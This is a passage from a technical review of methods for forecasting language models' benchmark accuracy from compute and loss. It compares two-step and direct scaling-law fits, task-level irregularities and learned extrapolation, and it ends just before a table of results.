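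Likelihood scores reduced the compute needed for the simple ranking. With them, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of pairs on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag using models with 0.01% of the target compute. But their scores were average probabilities rather than average log-probabilities. If the probability of one answer rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, its loss falls by 6.9, while the average probability over a benchmark hardly changes. The results support using probabilities in place of marks of 0 or 1, but they aren't a direct test of the loss on correct answers.

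On two sets of maths problems, predictions of the large models' accuracy stayed close to guessing whichever score was used for the small models, including likelihood. When Magnusson and colleagues instead predicted the large models' average probability of a correct solution, more than 80% of the predictions were right. One likely reason is that even the large models solved too few problems for accuracy to distinguish between them. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether a developer should accept the new target.

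*Olmo 3* (2025) uses loss on correct answers for early decisions. Its Base Easy tests measure the bits per byte of correct or human-written answers. It uses them for experiments with models of less than about 1 billion parameters, where accuracy is often at chance. For the final training run and later stages, it uses a second set of tests with ordinary benchmark scores.

To choose the mixture of training data, the researchers trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, varying the share of each type of text. For every task, they fitted a formula that predicted the loss on correct answers from these shares. They searched for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, while limiting how often any text could be repeated. In the final mixture, code made up 6.9% of the tokens, compared with 1.5% of the available text, and web pages about maths made up 2.6%,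 compared with 0.4%.

This procedure assumes only that a mixture with a lower loss in very small models will also be better in large ones, so it doesn't need an accuracy curve. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption by training small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. They averaged the loss on correct answers over 52 tasks in maths, programming and common sense. The rank correlation between small and large models was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with 1 million.

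These correlations are between losses, so they show that the ranking of the mixtures by loss is fairly stable as models grow, but not that the mixture with the lowest loss has the highest accuracy. For maths and programming, the measure also depends on the particular human-written solution in the test. A model could get better at solving problems in its own way without giving that solution a much higher probability.

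## The view that accuracy can be forecast directly from compute

Accuracy may follow a curve simple enough that forecasters can skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple argue this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a December 2025 preprint that later appeared at ICLR 2026. They fitted a two-constant formula to benchmark accuracy, and it forecast the accuracy of larger models better than two-step methods did. A year earlier, Bhagia and colleagues had tried a one-step fit on their ladder of small models and judged it less reliable than the two-step method.

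### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

If Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly and C is its training compute, the proposed law is

−ln Q = A / C^α

The forecaster fits A and α separately for each benchmark. Every tenfold increase in compute then divides −ln Q by the same factor. Undoing the logarithm gives the accuracy itself:

Q = e^(−A/C^α)

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test scores well above zero, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the score:

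Q = (measured accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

With a chance level of 25%, a measured accuracy of 40% becomes a Q of 0.20. When the score is corrected for answer length, they estimate the chance level instead of assuming it is one divided by the number of options. They estimate 21.5% for ARC-Challenge and 29.1% for ARC-Easy, although nearly all the questions in both have four options.

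GSM8K has no options to guess from, so its Q is simply the accuracy. The published constants give sensible accuracies only if the columns headed A and α actually hold e^(−α) and ln A. On that reading, α is 0.373 and A is about 1.23 × 10⁸ for GSM8K, and the law gives:

| Training compute (operations) | −ln Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.34 | 1% |
| 10²¹ | 1.84 | 16% |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 46% |
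| 10²³ | 0.33 | 72% |

The values in the second column shrink by a factor of 2.4 at each step, while accuracy stays near zero, climbs quickly and then slows down. The law is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and it is steepest where Q is 1/e, or 37%. It can therefore describe a sharp rise in accuracy as part of a smooth trend. The last row extrapolates beyond Apple's largest run, which used 3.8 × 10²² operations.

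The constants apply only to models trained on similar data. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K after 10²³ operations, far below the 72% in the table. Apple's training mixture added code and maths to web text, which probably explains part of the gap.

This method skips the loss on correct answers, but −ln Q is itself like a loss, because it equals the loss a model would have if it gave the correct answer a probability of Q. The law also has the same form as the power laws for validation loss, except that it omits the constant E, which represents the loss that no model can remove.

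OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used a similar quantity, but took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, whereas Krajewski and colleagues at Apple average the pass rates first. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 28%, OpenAI's method gives 0.69 and Apple's gives −ln 0.59, or 0.53. Apple's figure converts directly back to the benchmark score of 59%, without a second curve to relate the two. It also stays finite when a model never solves one of the problems, while OpenAI's becomes infinite.

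For exact-match tests, the law has a plausible explanation. If accuracy is p^L, where p is the chance of getting each of L tokens right, then

−ln Q = L × (−ln p)

If the loss per token falls towards zero as a power law, −ln Q does too. This account doesn't cover multiple choice, where the wrong options also matter, and it ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Krajewski and colleagues present the law as an empirical pattern and don't settle why it holds.

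### Model size, data and repeated attempts

The law in C works only when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, because two models with the same compute can differ in accuracy. For other cases, Krajewski and colleagues use a formula with separate terms for model size N and data D:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

For ARC-Challenge, the fitted values are A = 19,299, α = 0.46, B = 1,486 and β = 0.3075. With a budget of 5.8 × 10²¹ operations, a model with 7.05 billion parameters trained on 137 billion tokens has a predicted accuracy of about 47%, after converting Q back to the original scale. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 387 billion tokens uses the same compute but has a predicted accuracy of about 42%.

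A third version covers programming tests in which a model gets k attempts at each problem. With a success rate of q per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Krajewski and colleagues show that this is never less than kq × e^(−kq), and use that lower bound to motivate the formula

ln(−ln Q) = c₀ + c₁ ln C + c₂ ln k + c₃ (ln C × ln k)

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts vary with training compute. The bound is close to the true chance for hard problems, giving 9.0% instead of 9.6% when q is 0.01 and k is 10. But when q rises to 0.5, it gives 3.4% instead of 99.9%. The derivation also uses the same q for every problem, although real problems differ in difficulty. The formula therefore has to be judged by its fit to results on the two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and LBPP.

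### The test on larger models

Apple trained at least 130 models, the largest of which had 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens. The twelve benchmarks included ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval. To compare methods, Krajewski and colleagues fitted each curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then forecast the accuracy of models with compute budgets up to 6.7 times larger.

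One rival to the simple law was also a direct fit. It used a broken neural scaling law, from a family of curves that Caballero and colleagues had proposed for trends whose slope changes. With one change of slope, the formula is

accuracy = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here d sets the compute at which the slope changes, c₁ sets the size of the change, and f sets how gradual it is. With six constants, the curve can take many more shapes than the simple law.

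The other two competing methods first forecast the loss on correct answers and then used it to forecast accuracy, one with a straight line and the other with an S-shaped logistic curve. The first two result columns below give the average errors on the larger models, and the last two describe the fit to the smaller ones.

| Method | Relative error | Absolute error (points) | Typical fitting error (points) | R² of the fit |
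|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple direct law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.986 |
| Broken scaling law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.943 |
| Two-step, logistic curve | 6.35% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.974 |

The broken scaling law fitted the small models best but forecast slightly worse than the simple law, which is consistent with its extra constants having fitted noise. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken law to all their models, most of the changes of slope fell at 7 to 26 times the compute of the largest run. These bends are gradual enough to affect the curve within the measured range, but the data don't determine their positions precisely. For GSM8K, the fitted accuracy at unlimited compute was 152%. A curve like this may interpolate well, but its constants have no useful meaning outside the measured range.

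The large gap in the table between the direct methods and the two-step ones doesn't seem to come from a poor choice of loss. Krajewski and colleagues tried several quantities as a link to accuracy, including the log-probability of correct answers, the Brier score and the loss on different collections of web text. A logistic curve relating any of them to accuracy had an R² above 0.95. But R² is almost bound to be high when both quantities improve steadily over a wide range of compute. It measures how well a curve describes the models used to fit it, and a small error at the upper end may grow when the forecaster extends the curve.

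The test was also easier than a factor of 6.7 suggests. Apple lists ten models above the cutoff with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio it used for many of its experiments. Three of them share the largest size, but the smallest has only 1.2 times the cutoff compute, so an average over such models combines long extrapolations with very short ones.

The average error of 1.96% may not represent all twelve benchmarks either. In a separate experiment, Krajewski and colleagues added a constant for the highest accuracy a benchmark allows. On seven benchmarks the fitted maximum was 100%, which makes the formula identical to the simple law. The errors on these seven included 11.0% on GSM8K, 6.9% on TriviaQA and 6.2% on LBPP. With an error of 11.0% among the twelve benchmarks, the standard deviation in the main comparison would have been at least 2.7 points, but the reported figure is 1.2. The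 main comparison must have used fewer benchmarks or a fitting procedure that gave quite different results.

The law forecast the average score over ten benchmarks with a relative error of 2.08%, about the same as its average error on single benchmarks. This suggests that its errors on different benchmarks tend to be in the same direction, since independent errors would partly cancel.

### How errors compound in a two-step forecast

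Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor results of two-step forecasts to compounding errors. A mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy, and the accuracy curve adds a mistake of its own. For small errors,

accuracy error ≈ (slope of the accuracy curve × loss error) + error of the curve itself

The slope is negative because a higher loss means a lower accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for their 7-billion-parameter model show how the two parts combine. The figures below are approximate because they come from their rounded constants.

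| | ARC-Challenge | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Actual loss | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Change in accuracy for each 0.01 of extra loss | −1.1 points | −1.0 points |
| Accuracy error from the loss forecast | −5.8 points | −4.0 points |
| Accuracy error from the curve | −4.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Total | −10.5 points | −1.2 points |

These totals agree with the errors of 10.4 and 1.2 points that Bhagia and colleagues reported. On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the accuracy forecast too low, so their errors added together. On SocialIQA, the forecast loss was also too high, but the accuracy curve overestimated accuracy, which cancelled most of the error.

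A two-step forecast can therefore be less accurate than a direct fit, but it doesn't have to be. If the curves for loss and accuracy are both right, substituting the loss curve into the accuracy curve gives the right curve for accuracy against compute. A direct fit can also magnify small mistakes. Suppose α is too low by 0.02, the curve is correct at the largest fitted model, and the true value of Q for the target model is 50%. The error in Q is then about 1.3 points if the target has 6.7 times as much compute as the largest fitted model, 3.1 points at 80 times and 3.7 points at 200 times.

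The fit to the small models also gives some reason to doubt that compounding is the full explanation. Krajewski and colleagues say that two-step curves often fitted these models better than direct ones but extrapolated worse. This happened on ARC-Challenge, where the logistic version fitted better than the broken scaling law. On average, however, both two-step methods fitted the small models worse than either direct method, so they were less accurate even before extrapolation. This may be because the fitting program adjusts each step separately and never minimises the final error in accuracy.

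### The conflicting result from the ladder

To make a one-step forecast, Bhagia and colleagues merged their two formulas into one:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))) + b

The expression inside the inner brackets takes the place of the loss, but the fit uses no measurements of loss. The formula has seven constants. In a later version of their study, Bhagia and colleagues say that a one-step forecast missed by more than 30 points. The relative errors they give for the 7-billion-parameter target are much less dramatic:

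| Benchmark | Two-step forecast | One-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| PIQA | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| SocialIQA | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 21.7% |
| Average | 5.9% | 6.8% |

The one-step forecast was better on four benchmarks and worse on the other four. Its largest error, on ARC-Challenge, was about 13 points. The miss of more than 30 points presumably comes from a different target or a different version of the fit. The one-step fit failed more fundamentally on CommonsenseQA, where the fitted accuracy didn't change with model size. Bhagia and colleagues reasonably concluded that this formula was less robust, but these results don't show that every direct forecast will fail.

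Apple's successful direct fits differed from this one in several ways:

| | Apple's direct law | One-step fit on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2, or 4 with separate N and D | 7 |
| Chance level | Set before fitting the curve | Fitted |
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | Fitted |
| Training runs | Dozens at one token ratio | 16 |
| Tokens per parameter in the small models | Fixed for the two-constant law | 20 to 200 |
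| Tokens per parameter in the targets | About 20 | About 570 and 380 |
| Largest target compared with the fitted models | 6.7 times the compute | About 80 and 200 times the compute |

The most likely causes of a very large forecasting error seem to be the number of constants in the fit and how it treats the highest possible accuracy. When most small models are on the lower part of an S-shaped curve, it is hard to tell from their scores where the curve will level off. Bhagia and colleagues' two-step fit avoids this problem by adding an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy, which their one-step fit cannot do because it does not use loss.

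A badly wrong curve can look good over a short extrapolation, as Apple's own experiment with a fitted maximum accuracy shows. The maximum was 90% for PIQA and 91% for HellaSwag, which is plausible if some questions are faulty or ambiguous. But it was 78% for WinoGrande and 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions, and Krajewski and colleagues consider both figures unlikely to be correct. The WebQS forecast was still off by only 1.3%, because the target models were close to those used to fit the curve. For a much larger model, the same curve could never predict more than 51%, and the error could reach tens of points.

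The difference in range makes the two sets of results hard to compare, but range alone probably doesn't explain a 30-point miss. In the example above, a mistake of 0.02 in α produced an error of less than 4 points even at 200 times the compute. The token ratio is a separate difficulty, because Apple's two-constant law gives the same forecast for a heavily trained small model and a larger one with the same compute, so it isn't suited to the ladder's targets. The four-constant version could make the forecast, but Apple tested it only at ratios of up to about 160 tokens per parameter, well below those of both targets.

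Noise probably hurt the one-step fit as well, because the fit had only 16 final results to determine seven constants. It couldn't use the intermediate checkpoints that supplied most of the points for the two-step accuracy curve. An intermediate checkpoint's loss and accuracy are usable as a pair, but its accuracy is lower than that of a model whose training was planned to end there, because the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training) hasn't yet fallen to its final value. Being able to use these checkpoints is an advantage of the two-step method when training runs are scarce. Apple had far more completed runs and fewer constants to fit.

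Chance level matters less than it might seem. The ladder's two-step curves, with chance level as a free parameter, gave 22% for ARC-Challenge, 26% for HellaSwag and 54% for PIQA. Apple's estimates were 21.5%, 25.2% and about 53%. The two clearly disagreed only on ARC-Easy, where the ladder gave 35% and Apple 29%.

Each group seems to have tested the other's approach in a weak form. Apple's two-step forecasts averaged errors of more than 6% for targets at most 6.7 times beyond the fitted models. On the ladder, the average error over eight benchmarks was about 6% for targets 80 and 200 times beyond the fitted models. The benchmarks differ, but a shorter extrapolation should normally be easier, so the two-step method can probably do better on Apple's models than it did in Apple's test. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple copied the logistic curve that Bhagia and colleagues used on the ladder,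 but apparently not the artificial point or the pairs from intermediate checkpoints.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A fair comparison would apply the best version of each method to the same models. A researcher could fit Apple's four-constant law to the final accuracies of the 16 ladder models, with the chance level and the maximum fixed in advance, and then forecast the accuracies of the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. If the errors were as small as those of the two-step method, the problem with the original one-step fit would have been its formula. If they were still large, the loss measurements would be adding information that accuracy alone doesn't provide. MMLU would be an especially informative test, because the two-step method had a clear advantage on it and Apple's twelve benchmarks don't include it.

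The reverse test is also possible because Krajewski and colleagues have released the losses and benchmark results of all their models. A researcher could fit a loss formula with separate terms for N and D, add the artificial point to the accuracy curve, and repeat the comparison. Lowering the cutoff to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations would mean that the largest models used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest fitted ones. The researcher should then list the errors by distance from the cutoff, so that easy forecasts near it don't obscure failures on distant targets.

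Krajewski and colleagues at Apple have done part of this work by moving the cutoff as low as 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. They counted a method as successful if its average relative error was below 10%. The simple law was the most reliable, followed by the broken scaling law, and both two-step methods had to be fitted to much larger models to succeed consistently. This is the best evidence that the direct law's advantage isn't confined to short extrapolations. But the test averages the error over all the models above each cutoff, and it uses the same two-step methods as the main comparison.

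### Conditions on the direct law

Krajewski and colleagues fit the simple law only to models that score at least 5 points above chance, or 2 points for LBPP. This threshold is necessary because the logarithms magnify the effect of noise near chance on the fit. On a test with a chance level of 25%, a rise from 27% to 28% changes ln(−ln Q) by 0.12, three times as much as a rise from 60% to 61%, which changes it by 0.04. However, filtering by measured score makes the bottom of the curve look slightly too high, because models near the threshold stay in if noise raises their scores and drop out if noise lowers them. A forecaster also needs enough models above the threshold to fit the law, and the compute this takes varies by benchmark.

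All the models were standard transformers trained with one modern recipe. Krajewski and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or models further trained to follow instructions. They warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

They repeated the experiment with a second training dataset, the web text in C4, using 44 compute budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. The law again fitted well on the eight benchmarks where accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance. On programming and maths, the models performed at chance level because C4 contains too little relevant text. A forecaster can't use a curve fitted to one data mixture to predict accuracy for another, even if the same formula fits both.

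Lourie, Hu and Cho go further in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), arguing that a trend found in one experimental setting may be absent in another. A better formula can't solve that problem if the small models differ from the target model in a way that changes the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* argues that no simple family of formulas can describe every benchmark. Apple's results cover selected benchmarks under fixed conditions, so they don't contradict either claim.

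The ICLR abstract of *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* makes a narrower case than the preprint's. In the preprint's abstract, Krajewski and colleagues write that the direct law extrapolates better than two-step forecasts, which are prone to compounding errors. The ICLR abstract omits both claims, as well as repeated attempts and the second data mixture. It emphasises the two-constant law and the extrapolation to budgets 6.7 times larger. This shorter abstract may be an earlier version rather than a retreat from the preprint's claims, because Krajewski and colleagues still promise on the conference's website to release their results, while the preprint describes them as released.

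The forecasts also lack prediction intervals, which would give a range of likely accuracies for the large model. Krajewski and colleagues suggest calculating them by bootstrapping, refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the small models. This would show how far noise and the choice of runs could move the forecast. But every refit would use the same formula, so the interval would still be too narrow if accuracy stopped following that formula at larger scales.

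## The view that many tasks follow no regular curve

Two-step forecasts and direct fits both assume that accuracy follows a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho dispute this for most tasks. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier forecasting study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The earlier study was more optimistic, largely because it forecast the average over many tasks.

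### An average that is easy to forecast

That study is by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They then forecast benchmark results from validation loss instead of the loss on correct answers. If L is the validation loss and Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, their curve is

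Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ determine how the error falls as the loss improves. For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted curve was

Err = 0.857 − 2.21 × e^(−0.715L)

Another formula predicts L from compute and the ratio of training tokens to parameters. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, it predicts a loss of about 2.46, which the curve converts into an error of about 48%, averaged over 17 tasks. The relative difference between the forecast and the measured error was 0.05%. The six models used for fitting took a twentieth of the large model's compute.

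Separate curves for single tasks did much worse. The table gives the relative errors, in percent, for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
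| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

These are errors in the predicted share of wrong answers. For a model that gets 35% of questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the prediction is off by 28 percentage points.

Averaging over tasks reduces independent scatter, just as averaging over questions does. It also smooths out jumps, because when ten tasks each jump at a different loss, their average rises gradually. Gadre and colleagues averaged the tasks before fitting the curve, so irregularities in any one task had little effect on the curve's constants.

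The average can also hide changes on individual tasks that matter to a developer. If accuracy rises by 10 points on one task and falls by 10 on another, the average doesn't change. Tasks on which every model scores near chance make the average easier to forecast, because they contribute a nearly constant amount. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance on each. When they averaged all 46 tasks instead, the relative error of the forecast stayed below 3%.

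The relative error of 0.05% is partly luck. It equals about 0.02 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated training runs, even in averages over several tasks. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the six models used for fitting, the relative error rose to 10.64%, or about 5 percentage points. Some single-task forecasts were even less stable. Without that model, the HellaSwag error for RefinedWeb fell from 82% to 6.5%, but the OpenBookQA error for C4 rose from 17% to 96%. The large errors on single tasks may therefore come as much from fitting three constants to six models as from the tasks themselves.

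### Forty-six tasks sorted by shape

Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against validation loss for each of the 46 tasks and sorted the plots into six classes by eye. The number of tasks in each class comes from a list in Robertson (2025), *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, a blog post that examines their method.

| Class | What happens to accuracy as loss improves | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
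| Predictable | Rises with little scatter | 18 | HellaSwag |
| Inverse | Falls | 4 | Elementary maths questions from BIG-Bench |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | 6 | CommonsenseQA |
| Noisy | Rises with a lot of scatter | 7 | BoolQ |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | 9 | MathQA, a set of maths word problems |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 2 | Computer-science problems from BIG-Bench |

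*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) used a public contest with prizes to collect 11 datasets that also show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse on them. One cause it identifies is that models may repeat a memorised sequence instead of following the instructions in the prompt. The entrants were looking for such tasks, so the contest shows that these tasks exist but not how common they are.

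Some tasks outside the predictable class may still be easy to forecast. On a trendless task, a forecast of no change may be quite accurate. On an inverse task, a forecaster can extrapolate the decline if the chosen formula allows accuracy to fall. Breakthrough and nonmonotonic tasks are harder to forecast because the early part of the curve gives little indication of later accuracy.

### What counts as predictable

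The 39% figure depends on how strictly "regular" is defined. Lourie, Hu and Cho had in mind curves that become straight lines after a simple transformation, such as the exponential curve that Gadre and colleagues used. That definition excludes the two breakthrough tasks, although two-step forecasts usually assume S-shaped curves like theirs. Counting those two as regular raises the share to 43%. Adding the seven noisy tasks, on which accuracy does improve, raises it to 59%.

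Lourie, Hu and Cho calculated R² for every fit but set no cut-off. They argue that researchers who disagree about particular plots would also disagree about formal criteria. That may be true, but a numerical cut-off would let others reproduce the count.

To see how much the count could vary, Robertson had OpenAI's o3 model label the same plots four times, with different readings of "predictable". It labelled 3, 23, 24 and 30 tasks as predictable, and the counts of 24 and 30 came from the same instructions. The count of 3 deserves little weight, because o3 left out HellaSwag but included a test that has only 32 questions and that Lourie, Hu and Cho had called noisy.

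If that attempt is excluded, the three other sets of labels and the original classification agree that 14 tasks are predictable and 16 are not, and disagree on the remaining 16. The predictable share could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 65%, and about a third of the tasks look irregular in all four classifications. One language model produced all the new labels, so they are weaker evidence than labels from several independent people would be.

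A smooth plot also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. ARC-Easy, LAMBADA, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag are among the 18 predictable tasks, yet the single-task forecasts by Gadre and colleagues missed by up to 82% on them. The "predictable" label is based on the finished plot, but a forecaster has only the part that comes from small models.

### Tasks the models could barely do

Many of the irregular curves come from tasks on which the models scored near chance. Gadre and colleagues selected 17 tasks because models scored above chance on them, and the table separates these from the other 29.

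| Class | 17 selected tasks | Other 29 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 11 | 7 |
| Inverse | 0 | 4 |
| Nonmonotonic | 2 | 4 |
| Noisy | 2 | 5 |
| Trendless | 0 | 9 |
| Breakthrough | 2 | 0 |

Of the selected tasks, 65% are predictable, compared with 24% of the others. All 13 inverse and trendless tasks are in the second group. On many of them, the models may have been too weak for accuracy to start rising, and stronger models might produce a regular curve.

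Some apparent declines may also be noise from small tests. Three of the four inverse tasks are sections of American entrance exams, with 206 to 510 questions each. When accuracy is near the chance level of 25%, their standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so a small shift in the models' answers could look like a trend. Test size doesn't explain the decline on the fourth task, elementary maths, which has 38,160 questions and a standard error of only 0.2 points.

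Scores near chance can't explain every irregular curve either. Six of the 17 selected tasks are still outside the predictable class, including BoolQ, with 3,270 questions, and CommonsenseQA, with 1,221. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the effect of chance, because selecting tasks on which a small model does well favours tasks on which accuracy rises.

The 39% is therefore a reasonable description of what a forecaster would see in models of this size on these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the other 61% of tasks have no regular curve at any scale. It also covers only curves plotted against loss on general text. Lourie, Hu and Cho didn't repeat the classification with loss on correct answers, which might have given more regular curves on some tasks.

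### Changing the text or the test

The same task can also have different curves in different experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured validation loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured validation loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at HellaSwag for a given loss.

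On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at the same loss on C4, but worse at the same loss on code.

In these comparisons, changing the validation text moved the points sideways on the plot but did not change any model's accuracy. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it usually has a high loss on code even if it is good at reading English. A C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is therefore likely to be stronger in other respects.

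This is a serious problem for anyone who uses validation loss to compare training collections. It is less serious for a forecaster who keeps the training data and validation text fixed, and Gadre and colleagues had recommended fitting a separate curve for each training collection.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared two sets of experiments that had ten tasks in common, those of Gadre and colleagues and the DataDecide suite. They measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 so that they could plot both sets on the same axis. Three tasks had clearly different curves:

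- On CommonsenseQA, accuracy switched direction in the first set but rose cleanly in DataDecide.
- On MMLU, accuracy rose in both, but the amount of scatter and the shape of the curve differed.
- On BoolQ, accuracy rose in the first set but had no visible trend in DataDecide.

Lourie, Hu and Cho explain that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend on BoolQ to appear, so the BoolQ result doesn't show a change in the underlying curve. The CommonsenseQA result is more worrying, but Gadre and colleagues used testing software that offered fewer answer options, and the prompts and model designs also differed. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

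Mistakes can also distort a curve. An early version of that testing software had wrong answer keys for SocialIQA, and Gadre and colleagues used it for at least some of their experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho write that they excluded SocialIQA from their analysis for this reason, but Robertson's list includes it among the seven noisy tasks. Without SocialIQA, the predictable share would be 18 of 45, or 40%.

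Poorly chosen training settings are another possible source of irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted loss formulas to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they found no regular curve. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

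Small models need such a long search because few combinations work well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries would therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

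These results are for loss and may explain less about accuracy. If bad settings raise a model's loss and lower its accuracy together, the model may just move back along the same curve of accuracy against loss. Bad settings would then harm a forecast from compute more than a forecast from loss. Gadre and colleagues had also tuned their models fairly thoroughly by training 435 small ones, though only at 20 tokens per parameter.

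### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues explain sharp curves differently, arguing that accuracy follows a regular curve once the loss is low enough. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA, accuracy improved from the start as training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed steadily.

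Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to improve at about the same loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four tasks. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, a small model trained on a lot of text can acquire an ability before a larger model trained on little text.

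On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also had a threshold, so the choice of metric can't explain the threshold there. Du and colleagues didn't report the same check for GSM8K, so exact-match scoring may still explain the flat part of the GSM8K curve.

Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks have a threshold because they are harder. On MMLU and C-Eval, the models may also have had to learn the answer format first, which would keep both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer low until they did. But performance on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions in a similar format, improved from the start, so format is probably not the whole explanation.

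All four thresholds were near 2.2, but this agreement is less striking because the tasks form two related pairs, one of exams and one of maths problems. The number also depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so another developer can't adopt it directly. A developer can find the threshold only by training a model past it. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss can't reveal every ability that will appear at a lower one.

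### Learning to extrapolate from past runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by Hu, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues, argues that no simple formula can describe all the shapes accuracy curves take. It therefore proposes training a neural network on many past training runs to learn how these curves usually continue.

During a training run, the network forecasts the model's accuracy on a task after a chosen amount of further training, with a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. It uses the model's accuracies on the task so far, the amount of compute between those measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. Hu and colleagues trained the network on 9,504 accuracy curves from DataDecide models, covering six model sizes, 24 training collections and 66 tasks.

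They tested it on runs outside its training data, including runs of models from other families with up to 12 billion parameters. The network received the accuracies from the first 20% of each run and forecast the rest. Its average absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert validation loss into accuracy. The forecast ranges contained 77.6% of the measured accuracies, close to the intended 80%. Given the start of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would have the higher final accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

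The comparison gave the logistic curves one advantage and two disadvantages. Hu and colleagues gave them the true validation loss at every later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But the curves didn't use the run's early accuracies, and each task had a single curve for all 24 training collections, although Gadre and colleagues had advised against sharing a curve this way.

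Hu and colleagues also argue that averaging the loss over tokens loses useful information. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 on each of four tokens, and another has losses of 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Both average 2, but the first gives every token a probability of 0.14, while the second gives two tokens 0.61 and the other two 0.03. The second model has learned something the first has not, which may affect its accuracy on a particular task.

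They tested the argument by training a version of the network that used only past accuracies. The table gives the average errors on six benchmarks, in percentage points. The first column of results is for a baseline that always predicts the task's average accuracy in the training data.

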